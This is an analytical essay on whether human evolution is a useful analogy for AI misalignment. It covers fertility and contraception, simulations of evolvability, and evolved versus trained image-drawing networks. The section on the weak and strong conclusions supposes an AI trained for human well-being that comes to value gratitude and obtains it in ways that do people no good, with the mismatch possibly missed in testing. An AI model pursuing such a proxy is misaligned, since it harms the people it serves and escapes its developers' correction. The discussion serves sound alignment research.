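Defenders of the argument's second premise, that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, often cite modern contraception. Critics answer that people have always limited the size of their families.

According to a footnote in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. Infanticide is common in some modern hunter-gatherer societies, and a newborn will die if adults stop looking after it. So a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. People also had to want to keep their children alive, and most people still do.

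Family size also seems to have followed economic conditions for a long time. Children are a burden to foragers, who have smaller families, and useful workers to farmers, who have larger ones. The critics infer that selection gave people many desires and a flexible way of weighing children against other things. If so, a couple who prefer careers to a third child are using an old ability in a new setting. One suggestion is that growing wealth has made modern people more like foragers again.

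The history of infanticide is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A mother who abandons a newborn has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy, which contraception would have let her avoid. This is one reason to expect reliable contraception to reduce births much more than infanticide did. Foragers also had many more children than people in rich countries have now.

Limiting births can also increase fitness. Suppose a forager who has eight children close together can keep only two alive, while one who has five, further apart, can keep three alive. A perfect maximiser of fitness would use birth control in such conditions, so its long history does not show that people were always indifferent to fitness. Limiting births today is different because nearly all of the extra children would survive.

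### Births and population today

The United Nations puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady without migration. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having…* (2026) reports UN figures showing that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68 per cent of the world's people, are below that level.

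The world's population is still growing, because earlier high birth rates left many people of childbearing age. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses UN projections, puts it at 8.30 billion in 2026, growing by 0.83 per cent a year. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak this century, up from about 30 per cent in the estimates of a decade earlier.

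The decline may be further along than this. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that world fertility is already too low to maintain the population and expect it to peak in 2056. They do not insist on an exact date. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* explains that the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be less than the error in the data.

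Falling birth rates are weaker evidence of a departure from fitness than they appear. Prehistoric populations grew very slowly over the long run, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who lived to adulthood. If half of all children died young, that required about four births. Today most children survive, so the average woman, with 2.25 births, has about as many children who reach adulthood as her distant ancestors did.

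The difference between how many children people have and how many they could have has changed more. Many couples in rich countries could raise six children if they wanted to. Sperm donation is a more extreme case, since some donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. A man who could have 200 children this way but has only two is giving up 99 per cent of his possible reproduction. Few men show any interest in donating, which is probably the best evidence for the second premise.

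The critics answer that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. They think this explains men's indifference without supposing that an inner goal has diverged from evolution's. Defenders of the argument would explain it in the same way. Desires for sex and for children of one's own served fitness in the old conditions, but they don't lead men to donate now, when donating could greatly increase their fitness. The two sides disagree about whether to call this a failure.

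If a few donors had many times more children than other men for long enough, and their enthusiasm for donating were heritable, selection would make that enthusiasm common. Groups that want large families might also gradually replace those that don't. But customs and technology can change many times in the centuries this would take, so selection might not catch up.

Critics of the argument cite a 2022 poll in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and infer that the other 78 per cent had or wanted them. This is good evidence that people still want children. It doesn't show that they pursue fitness, because someone who wants two children and stops once she has them has a different goal.

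### Success without the matching goal

*Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that only the result matters, not people's motives. It scores extinction as zero and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. On this view, selection gave humans many overlapping drives that protect reproduction, so it doesn't matter that each fails in some people. The essay adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of earlier civilisations, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants.

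The lack of ruins from earlier species is poor evidence that intelligence is safe for the species that has it, because it is equally consistent with no earlier species having built cities. Humanity is the only known case, and its outcome is not yet settled. The essay also concedes that people could only ever find themselves in a lineage that had survived so far.

The essay's critics mainly object to the score, because selection favours genes that become relatively more common, whatever happens to population size. The essay's defenders find this standard absurd, because a gene that reduced a species from a million members to ten would count as a complete success if all ten carried it. The critics accept this consequence, which resembles the spread of defectors in the cooperation game described earlier.

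A comment in the discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* points out that human genes have made a great many copies of themselves without people needing to want this. A system can therefore produce the results its criterion rewards while pursuing something else. This is reassuring as long as that pursuit keeps producing those results, but it also means that good results so far cannot show what the system is pursuing.

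### The weak and the strong conclusion

The weak conclusion of the argument from evolution is that an inner goal can differ from the criterion that shaped it. Humans show this, and many critics accept it. The strong conclusion is that the goals of advanced AI systems will, by default, differ so much from what their developers trained them for that the result will be catastrophic. This strong conclusion requires further claims about how large the difference will be, what a powerful system would do because of it, and whether anyone could correct it in time.

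How far humans have departed from what evolution selected for depends on the standard of comparison. People achieve far less fitness than they could, and some defenders of the analogy say that an AI system no closer to human values than people are to maximizing fitness would be a disaster. But people still largely have the desires that selection gave them, such as those for food, sex, status and the safety of their children.

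Contraception lets people satisfy lust without having children, so lust now largely fails to serve its reproductive function. Love for one's children still serves that function much better. It leads parents to protect and feed their children, and most parents would not accept a pleasant substitute that left the children worse off. Suppose that a company trains an AI system to promote people's well-being. If the system comes to want expressions of gratitude, it may find ways to obtain them that do people no good, as people found ways to have sex without having children. If it comes to care about the people themselves, its concern may last as parental love has. Human evolution produced both kinds of outcome, but the strong conclusion assumes something like the first and the critics' optimism assumes the second.

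The critics also expect the better outcome because developers could train an AI system for human well-being and nothing else, whereas selection gave people other desires that sometimes outweigh their desire for children. But selection, described abstractly, also had only one criterion, and it still produced many drives. A company that rewards only well-being might likewise end up with a system that likes gratitude, dislikes complaints and has several other habits that happened to earn rewards.

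The history of contraception supports something between the two conclusions. People's desires stayed much the same while their knowledge grew, and that knowledge let them satisfy lust without conceiving. A mismatch that had been harmless became important as people became more capable. This is a reason to expect some mismatches in AI systems to appear only as the systems become more capable, though it gives no estimate of how serious they will be. Developers who discover a mismatch in testing can retrain the system, but they will miss it if the system is not yet capable enough to reveal it.

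## How selection in changing environments can find general structure

Natural selection can favour a trait only for what it does in the present environment. We can therefore see how selection could build specific drives more easily than how it could build general structure that also works in situations no ancestor met. Biologists face a version of this puzzle in explaining how evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, itself evolves. For example, animals gain nothing today from being able to produce the longer-legged descendants their lineage will need in a thousand generations.

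Selection can find general structure only if past and future environments have something in common. Suppose that a mammal's ancestors lived sometimes on open plains, where long legs helped, and sometimes in dense scrub, where short ones did. In both places the four legs had to match. If a separate gene controls each leg, going from short to long takes four mutations, and an animal with only one of them limps. If a single growth signal reaches all four legs, one mutation is enough. Whenever the environment changes, animals with the shared signal have well-proportioned offspring sooner. The signal spreads because those offspring do better at once, but it also makes legs longer than any the lineage has had before easy to evolve.

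Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe this as the difference between adapting a solution and adapting a model of good solutions. Legs of a certain length are a solution, while the shared signal amounts to a model because it captures what all the good solutions had in common. They argue that selection on the interactions between genes works like a simple form of learning in the brain, in which neurons that are often active together become more strongly connected. When selection repeatedly favours two genes being active at the same time, it also favours interactions that switch them on together. Mutation changes an interaction slightly at random and the change spreads if it helps, so nothing has to work out which interaction to strengthen.

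Watson and colleagues also raise the objection that selection may just find whatever did well across past environments, which would be ordinary evolution and not the evolution of evolvability. To answer it, researchers have to leave some environments out of a lineage's history and then test how well the lineage adapts to them.

### Logic circuits with interchangeable parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, did this in computer simulations. In one, the organisms were logic circuits with four inputs (x, y, w and z), one output and up to twelve gates. A 104-bit genome specified each circuit's wiring. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. A population of 5,000 circuits mutated and reproduced for 100,000 generations.

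The goals were built from smaller parts. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and EQ gives 1 if they are the same. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

and another replaced the first XOR with EQ. These two goals require opposite outputs in every case where w and z are equal, which is 8 of the 16, so a circuit that is perfect at one scores only 50 per cent on the other. But a circuit with one part for x and y, another for w and z, and a third that combines them can move between the goals by changing a single part. In the control runs the goal never changed. In the other runs it switched every 20 generations between related goals of this kind, which the researchers call modularly varying goals.

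The control runs produced compact circuits whose wiring did not divide into parts. Circuits that evolved under varying goals had a separate part for each piece of the problem. After a few thousand generations, they could adapt to a change of goal often within one generation and usually through one or two mutations. Control circuits needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. In the circuits with separate parts, a change at one of a few key positions in the genome could turn an XOR into an EQ.

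This shows only memory, because the circuits had already evolved under these goals. To test for generalisation, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of organisms from the two histories, set a new goal and recorded whose descendants took over. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, the circuits from varying goals won about 75 per cent of the contests. When one part was new, such as an AND in place of an XOR, they won about 70 per cent. When the goal was a randomly chosen function, they won only about half. Their advantage was therefore limited to goals that divide into the same parts.

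The second simulation used RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. The parts were loops, and the goal was a target shape in which individual loops opened or closed. Molecules that had evolved under varying goals won about 68 per cent of contests over new combinations of familiar loops, but had no significant advantage when a loop was new. Parter and colleagues suggest that varying goals helped the circuits more because a circuit can reach its goal with or without separate parts, whereas any RNA molecule that folds into the target shape already has separate loops.

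Populations with varying goals had less genetic variation than the controls, so their quick adaptation did not come from having many different individuals, one of which happened to suit the new goal. Instead, the effect of mutations had changed. In the circuits, a typical mutation disturbed the other parts only about a quarter as much as in the controls. In the RNA, mutations had larger effects on the loop where they occurred.

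The adaptable circuits used more gates than any single goal required. When the researchers held the goal constant and slightly penalised circuits with more than ten gates, this adaptability largely disappeared within a few tens of generations.

These results complicate a point made by critics of the argument from evolution, who stress that selection keeps changing the traits it favours. In the simulations, changing goals produced general structure, while a constant goal produced special-purpose wiring. This is very small-scale evidence that an outer process can produce general competence. The simulations can't show whether the process also produces a matching general aim, because logic circuits have no aims.

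### Why alternating goals reveal the parts

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In its smallest version, an organism has two inputs and two outputs, and each output should equal its own input. The first output is

a × (first input) + b × (second input)

where a and b can evolve. Fitness falls as the output moves away from the wanted value, and there is also a small cost proportional to a² + b², which represents the burden of building the connections.

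In environment 1, both inputs are 1 and the first output should be 1, so a and b must add up to 1. The penalty is smallest when a = b = ½, where it is half the penalty for a = 1 and b = 0. In environment 2, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the first output should still be 1, so a − b must equal 1. The penalty is then smallest when a = ½ and b = −½. Either environment alone therefore favours an organism that mixes its inputs, but only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both.

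If the environments alternate, selection finds this solution quickly. Suppose a and b both start at 0. In environment 1, selection raises them equally until each is ½. When environment 2 arrives, the output is ½ − ½ = 0 instead of 1, so selection raises a and lowers b by equal amounts until a is 1 and b is 0. After that, a switch no longer worsens the match between the outputs and the environment's requirements. The organism also responds correctly to new inputs such as 3 and 5, for which its first output is 3, while an organism that evolved only in environment 1 would give 4.

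The model also explains why adaptation is faster when environments alternate. In a constant environment, selection soon finds a combination that gives the right output, but after that only the small cost moves the organism towards the best one. The smaller the cost, the longer this takes. Alternation avoids the delay because, except for the shared solution, every combination that works in one environment does badly in the other. If environment 1 becomes permanent, the cost slowly pulls a and b back to ½ each, and the separation between the parts is lost.

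Kashtan and colleagues point out that the model leaves out much of what makes evolution difficult. It has no inferior peaks where a population could get stuck, and it can solve all its goals even if they are presented simultaneously, which more realistic systems generally cannot do. With three or more inputs, two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common, so a population that alternates between them wanders around a compromise that meets neither goal well.

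There is some evidence that real organisms fit the pattern. Kashtan and colleagues cite a study in which bacteria that live inside other cells, a fairly constant environment, had less modular metabolic networks than bacteria in varied environments such as soil. The comparison is suggestive, but bacteria inside cells also differ in other ways, such as having lost many genes because their hosts supply what those genes once made.

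### Learning eight targets from three

In *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested how closely this kind of evolution follows the rules of machine learning. They simulated an insect-like organism with four parts, such as antennae and forewings, each of which can be present or absent. A network of interacting genes turns an initial pattern of gene activity into the adult form. Mutations alter both the initial pattern and, much more slowly, the interactions. Selection keeps a mutation if it brings the adult form closer to the current target.

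Four parts with two states each allow 16 combinations. The researchers treated eight of them as targets, the class to be learned, and the other eight as their mirror images. They selected the network on only three of the targets, switching from one to another every K generations, for 24 million generations. They then froze the interactions, started development from 5,000 random patterns of gene activity and counted the adult forms that resulted. An ideal network would produce all eight targets equally often, and nothing else.

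| Generations between switches (K) | Turns per target | Forms that development produced | Equivalent in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 million | One average form, unlike any target | Underfitting |
| 40,000 | 200 | The three targets and, less often, three new combinations | Overfitting |
| 2 million | 4 | The first two targets | Underfitting |
| 4 million | 2 | The first target | Underfitting |

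Underfitting means that a system fails to capture even the examples it learned from. When the target switched every two generations, selection barely changed the network between switches, so the network settled on the most common state of each part across the three targets. When the target switched every four million generations, the network adapted so thoroughly to the first target that it could no longer produce the others. Engineers see similar failures in machine learning when each example changes a network too little or too much.

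A system overfits when it captures its examples too closely, including their accidental features, and does worse on new ones. With intermediate switching, the network produced some new combinations of familiar parts, but it favoured the targets it had already met. Kouvaris and colleagues tracked this over time in a separate run with K = 20,000. At first the network improved on both the three training targets and the full set of eight, but later it kept improving on the three while getting worse on the eight. No rate of switching made it produce the whole class.

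Three examples are bound to mislead the network in this way. Across all eight targets, any two parts, such as the antennae and the tail, match in four cases and differ in four, so the state of one does not predict the state of the other. In a set of three targets, two parts cannot match exactly half the time. The set therefore always contains some association between the parts that the full class lacks, and selection strengthens gene interactions that reproduce it.

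Machine-learning engineers reduce overfitting by regularisation, which adds a pressure towards simpler models. Kouvaris and colleagues tried three biological counterparts. Random noise in the targets delayed overfitting but did not prevent it. A cost on the squares of the connection strengths, which mainly penalises strong connections, stopped the network from getting worse but left it biased towards the old targets. A cost on the absolute strengths, which favours fewer connections, reduced the error on the full class to zero. The network then produced all eight targets, including one that the other networks could not produce.

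Weakening a connection from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the cost by 0.01 if the cost depends on absolute strength, but by only 0.0003 if it depends on the square. The squared cost therefore has little effect on connections that are already weak, while the absolute cost keeps shrinking them until they disappear, unless they contribute enough to fitness. Interactions within a part contribute a lot, because the genes for a part must always work together. Interactions between parts only reproduce coincidences in the three targets. Weighting the cost at 0.22 gave perfect generalisation, but weighting it at 0.4 prevented the network from learning anything.

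This required no foresight, because fitness depended only on how well the network matched the current target and on a penalty for its current connections. The penalty has a biological basis, since real cells use resources to make the proteins through which genes regulate each other. The simulation also followed a single genotype at a time, so more adaptable lineages could not outcompete less adaptable ones. General structure evolved because the simpler network was also fitter at each step.

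### Simple rules and chosen environments

A preference for simplicity helps only if the environment is simple in a suitable way. In *How to fit in*, Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson (2020) studied simulated cells that switch a gene on or off in response to chemical signals. Suppose a cell's ancestors needed the gene on when signal A came alone, and off when A and B came together. Four rules fit this history, including "on unless B is present" and "on if exactly one signal is present". The rules differ in whether the gene is on when A is absent. The first rule is simpler because it depends on only one signal.

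In one experiment, selection acted on responses to four of the eight possible combinations of three signals. The evolved cells tended to respond to the other four by the simplest rule that fitted the first four. They did better than random guessing when the correct rule was simple and worse when it was complicated. A moderate penalty on connections improved the results for simple rules and worsened them for complicated ones. The bias toward simplicity did not require past selection for it. Among about 100,000 randomly generated gene networks, Brun-Usan and colleagues found complicated responses about a tenth as often as simple ones.

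In *The variability of evolvability* (2025), Petak, Frati and colleagues asked how much earlier findings depended on the environments researchers had chosen. They simulated gene networks that grow a two-dimensional pattern row by row, and compared evolution under 105 different pairs of alternating targets with evolution under constant targets. The two targets in each pair shared an underlying structure because the same growth rule produced both from different starting rows.

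Overall, alternation raised the average fitness of populations and made them more robust to mutation, but its effect on the best fitness they reached varied between pairs of targets. For some pairs, networks evolved that could switch from one target pattern to the other with a few mutations, much as Parter's circuits had. For others, a single network evolved to grow both patterns without any mutation, each from its own starting row. Alternation could also do harm. Under one growth rule, adapting to the first target left the population in a region where most mutations did not change its fitness on the second. Alternation is therefore not guaranteed to help selection find the structure that two targets share.

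Environments can also vary from place to place. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, modelled a population in which each individual meets one of many local conditions at random, as different antibody-producing cells might meet different variants of a virus. A specialist does very well in some conditions and badly in others, while a generalist does moderately well in all of them. A specialist with a slightly higher average than the generalist would win in a very large population.

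In a smaller population, the specialist's uneven results put it at a disadvantage. In the model, the direct penalty is roughly the variance in fitness divided by the population size. If a specialist's fitness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the variance is 0.25, and in a population of 128 the penalty is only about 0.002. Yet simulated populations of that size shifted towards generalists much more than we would expect from such a small penalty. Ferretti and colleagues attribute this to greater random fluctuations in populations of specialists, which make those populations less stable. The effect depends on population size, so it is less likely to explain generalists in very large populations.

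### Bacteria that evolved a genetic switch

The simulations all rely on environments the researchers designed. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) worked with living bacteria over three years. In a still tube of liquid, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can evolve a type that makes cellulose and forms a floating mat near the oxygen. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. These mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours other mutants that form a new mat.

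The researchers made lineages switch repeatedly between the two types. They founded a tube with bacteria of one type, waited three or six days, and looked for colonies of the other type in a sample. A single such colony founded the next tube, so every switch required a new mutation. A lineage that failed to produce the required type died out, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each.

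In one population, the bacteria first switched through mutations in many different genes. Later, most switches involved a single gene that restrains cellulose production, and in particular a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters causes the cell to misread everything after it. The gene then fails, and the cell makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. The gene also works with three extra copies, because they add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

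When a sequence is repeated, the cell's copying machinery is more likely to slip and add or drop a copy. One extra copy made these errors about 150 times more frequent than they had been just before, and with five extra copies they were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. The mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise. As switching through this sequence became common, the share of lineages that died out at each transition fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

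This result depended on selection between lineages as well as between cells. A bacterium that needs to make cellulose can break the gene by duplicating the seven letters or through damage that is hard to undo. Both may work equally well in its present tube, but the lineage will need a working gene again at the next transition. Cells that inherited the initial duplication were about five times as likely to survive that transition as cells with any other mutation. Lineages with irreparable damage died, and copies of the surviving lineages replaced them. Without this replacement, all four populations would have gone extinct early.

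Selection between cells favored many of the changes that led to the switch. Before the switch took over, the gene had accumulated 24 mutations, each of which had caused a useful change of type at the time, so none needed a future benefit to spread. Some damaged the gene's product, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to mutation, so these changes also made the first duplication more likely.

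The researchers then repeated the experiment under harsher conditions. They started 32 lineages with one extra copy each, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the next. The lineages that lasted had instead added three copies. After ten transitions, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies and a maximum of 16.

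The local switch evolved in only one of the original four populations. Two others acquired faults in DNA repair that raised the mutation rate across the whole genome 300-fold and 350-fold. A higher mutation rate helps a lineage to switch but also exposes all its other genes to damage. The fourth population died out at the 48th transition.

The Max Planck Society's press statement *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) overstates the results when it says they challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The seven-letter sequence mutates often regardless of what the next tube requires, and it helps only because the same two conditions kept returning. In the simulations' terms, the bacteria evolved a memory of past targets. The experiment did not test whether they could generalise to a new target, and the sequence would probably help little if survival depended on a trait unrelated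 to cellulose.

Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages. They expect the closest natural conditions to occur among microbes that repeatedly face an immune system. Many disease-causing bacteria have mutation-prone repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their hosts. A bacterium with several such switches could produce combinations that its ancestors never used, which would be closer to what Parter's circuits did.

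Stored responses can also last a very long time. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes several species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally produce large "supersoldiers" but can be made to do so in the laboratory. The review infers that they have kept this path of development for 45 to 60 million years without using it. Like the bacterial switch, this path restores a form the lineage has had before.

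## Search without a fixed objective and the representations it produces

In the simulations with changing environments, researchers still decided what each organism should do. Some computer scientists claim that a search finds better abstractions when it has no target. They often cite natural evolution, which produced flight and the human brain without aiming at either. Their experimental evidence comes mainly from simulated robots in mazes and small neural networks that draw pictures.

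### Novelty search

An objective can mislead a search. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and each version of its control program is scored by how close the robot stops to the exit. If a dead end runs up to the wall beside the exit, programs that steer the robot into the dead end score well, while programs that start along the correct route, which first leads away from the exit, score badly and are discarded. Researchers call such an objective deceptive.

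Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced the score with a reward for being different. Their method, novelty search, keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and measures how far a new behaviour x is from the k most similar ones, μ₁ to μₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In the maze, a robot's behaviour was the place where it stopped, and its novelty was the average distance from there to the k nearest earlier stopping places. If k is 3 and those places are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. If they are 6, 7 and 8 metres away, the novelty is 7. The location of the exit does not affect the score. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there again scores close to zero, so the search moves elsewhere.

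On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3. Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged walker. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) adds that the networks that solved the maze were smaller when they were evolved by novelty search. This suggests that the search method affects how a solution works as well as whether the search finds one.

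The design of the experiment helped the robots reach the exit, though. The maze was enclosed, so a robot could stop in only a limited number of places, and the exit was one of them. The researchers also compared robots by where they stopped, which is what the task depended on. If they had compared wheel movements instead, the robots could have kept finding new ways to spin on the spot. Although novelty search has no target, it still has a selection criterion, and someone has to decide which differences count.

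### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let visitors breed images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more that they liked, and the program replaced the set with mutated offspring. After some generations the visitor could publish an image, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of 9,758 published images, which include recognisable faces, cars and insects.

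A small neural network draws each image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the image's centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The units in the network apply simple functions such as waves and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical about its centre, so a single bell-curve unit can make a whole picture symmetrical. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a unit or a connection.

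The site's best-known image is a skull that emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked them were not trying to breed a skull.

Woolley and Stanley then made the skull and five other Picbreeder images into targets. They used the same algorithm, but a program now chose the parents by how closely they resembled the target. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted 30,000 generations:

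| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

Their explanation is again deception. A doughnut does not look like a skull, so a program that rewards resemblance to the skull discards the doughnut. It instead rewards small patches that each add some structure and improve one part of the picture, and the network becomes a collection of these patches. They think a better measure of resemblance would not help, because it would penalise useful ancestors like the doughnut even more.

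The failures are less damning than they look. Each run tried 4.5 million candidates, against only 1,110 (74 generations of 15) in the skull's own line of descent. But the skull was never a target on Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley chose it afterwards from a large collection, so the runs had to reproduce one particular result. They accept that a person would also find it virtually impossible to breed the skull from scratch, and reply that the site's real achievement was a steady supply of interesting images. That is reasonable, but it means the success counts measure how hard a particular image is to find. Only the connection counts are evidence about abstraction, and they come from the three easiest images that the runs managed to reproduce.

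Some searches towards a target do succeed. Earle and colleagues point to earlier work in which rewarding diversity as well as resemblance to the target helped evolutionary search reproduce Picbreeder images. Gradient descent reproduces them easily if the network's layout is fixed in advance.

### Two networks, one skull

This made a closer comparison possible. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture, using the skull, the butterfly and an apple.

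Gradient descent got stuck when researchers tried it on the skull network's original, irregular wiring, so they rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave the same layered design random weights (the strengths of its connections) and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in the skull image. The two skull images are practically identical.

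The network is also small enough to show everything a single unit does. Kumar and colleagues recorded each unit's activity at every pixel position and displayed it as a picture. In the evolved skull network, most of these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks of fine detail that has little to do with a skull, and their two halves do not match until the output.

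Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network represents a regularity such as symmetry once and reuses it, and factored because separate features have separate controls. They call the second kind a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces and features that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional gradient descent tends to produce the second kind, possibly even in the largest models.

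Two programs can draw the same pair of eyes in different ways. One stores a single number, 3, and draws an eye wherever the distance from the centre line is 3. The other stores a separate number for each eye, and both happen to be 3. If someone changes one stored number to 4, the first program moves both eyes outwards, while the second moves only one and makes the face lopsided. The shared growth signal that kept a mammal's four legs the same length had the same advantage as the first program, because a change to the signal altered all four legs together.

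Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the real networks by varying one weight at a time and observing how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a viewer. The trained apple network has weights that change the apple's size, but they also change the stem. The researchers published examples favorable to each network and also released the complete set.

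*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) frames the hypothesis causally, saying that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. Kumar and colleagues think this matters because learning something new means changing weights. A network whose weights control the mouth or the eyes can easily produce useful variations, as an evolvable lineage can. They infer this advantage from the weight changes and do not measure how quickly each network learns a second picture.

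One objection is that the trained network might be orderly, but with features represented by combinations of units rather than single units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer's activity along the directions in which it varied most (principal component analysis). The trained skull network looked slightly tidier but still nothing like the evolved one. Since units can be combined in endless other ways, they also varied the weights in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. Networks built only from ReLUs, a standard type of unit, were disorderly too.

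### What else differed

These checks are strong evidence that networks with the same output can differ greatly inside. They do not show that the lack of a target caused the difference, because the two networks' histories also differed in several other ways.

Visitors to Picbreeder chose which images to breed. In the skull image's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry beautiful and to choose basic regularities early. If visitors kept preferring symmetrical images, there was selection *for* symmetry, in Sober's sense. The trained network never received a reward for symmetry itself. Picbreeder had no overall target, but its visitors' tastes guided selection, which makes it more like dog breeding than natural selection.

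Earle and colleagues tested how much the choosers matter by having AI models that can interpret images do the choosing, again without a target. In the standard set-up, the models bred dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, and the human archive was visibly more varied. Giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities closed most of the gap in variety, but between 10 and 20 per cent of the images in archives with many personalities were uninterpretable patterns. Removing the target was evidently not enough to reproduce what people had done. The study compared the images and not the internal units of the networks that produced them, so it does not show whether those networks had an orderly internal structure.

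The training task also did little to push gradient descent towards representing symmetry. The network received the right colour for each of the picture's 65,536 pixels, and it never had to predict the left half of a skull from the right half or draw a second skull. The evolved network's ancestors had produced many different pictures. Logic circuits that evolved under a constant goal also lacked separate parts, so the important difference may be whether there is one task or many related ones, not whether there is a target. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on two skulls, then four, then very many, and they leave open whether it would learn that skulls are symmetrical or just accumulate more patches.

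Another difference is that NEAT built the skull network up from a handful of connections, while gradient descent started with the full-sized layered version and random weights everywhere. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters more than NEAT does, because Woolley and Stanley's re-evolved networks also came from NEAT and were bloated. This is some evidence for their view, but a bloated network isn't necessarily tangled, and Woolley and Stanley counted connections without inspecting the units. Inspecting the units of the re-evolved crescent networks would be a more direct test, because the algorithm and picture would be the same and the main difference would be how the parents were chosen.

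### Orderly units from gradient descent

Two papers kept the target and changed something else. One of them, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), examined the role of wiring. The researchers kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections, randomised the other weights and trained the network by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the units became symmetrical, but the result was fragile and fell short of the original.

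They also found a way to reach such wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. Starting from a fully connected network, they repeatedly looked for pairs of units in the same layer with nearly the same activity, removed one of each pair and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer, more symmetrical units. To measure the improvement, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used an AI model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods of removing connections scored zero, so having few connections was not enough for a high score. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped with fewer or more.

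This seriously qualifies the hypothesis, because the target was the same fixed picture throughout, but it only partly rebuts it. Do and colleagues agree that ordinary gradient descent usually produces tangled representations, and when they trained one network on three different pictures, the order disappeared. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes more data alone will untangle a network, although three unrelated objects have less in common than a thousand skulls would.

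In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss function instead. They first repeated the butterfly experiment and again got irregular units from ordinary training. They then added a second network that compresses each unit's activity into a very short code and reconstructs it, and they penalised the drawing network when the reconstruction was poor. A symmetrical pattern is easier to compress than a random patchwork, so the penalty pushes the units towards regularity. In successful runs the units became much more orderly, but the result depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate. The replication is not independent, since Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote this paper.

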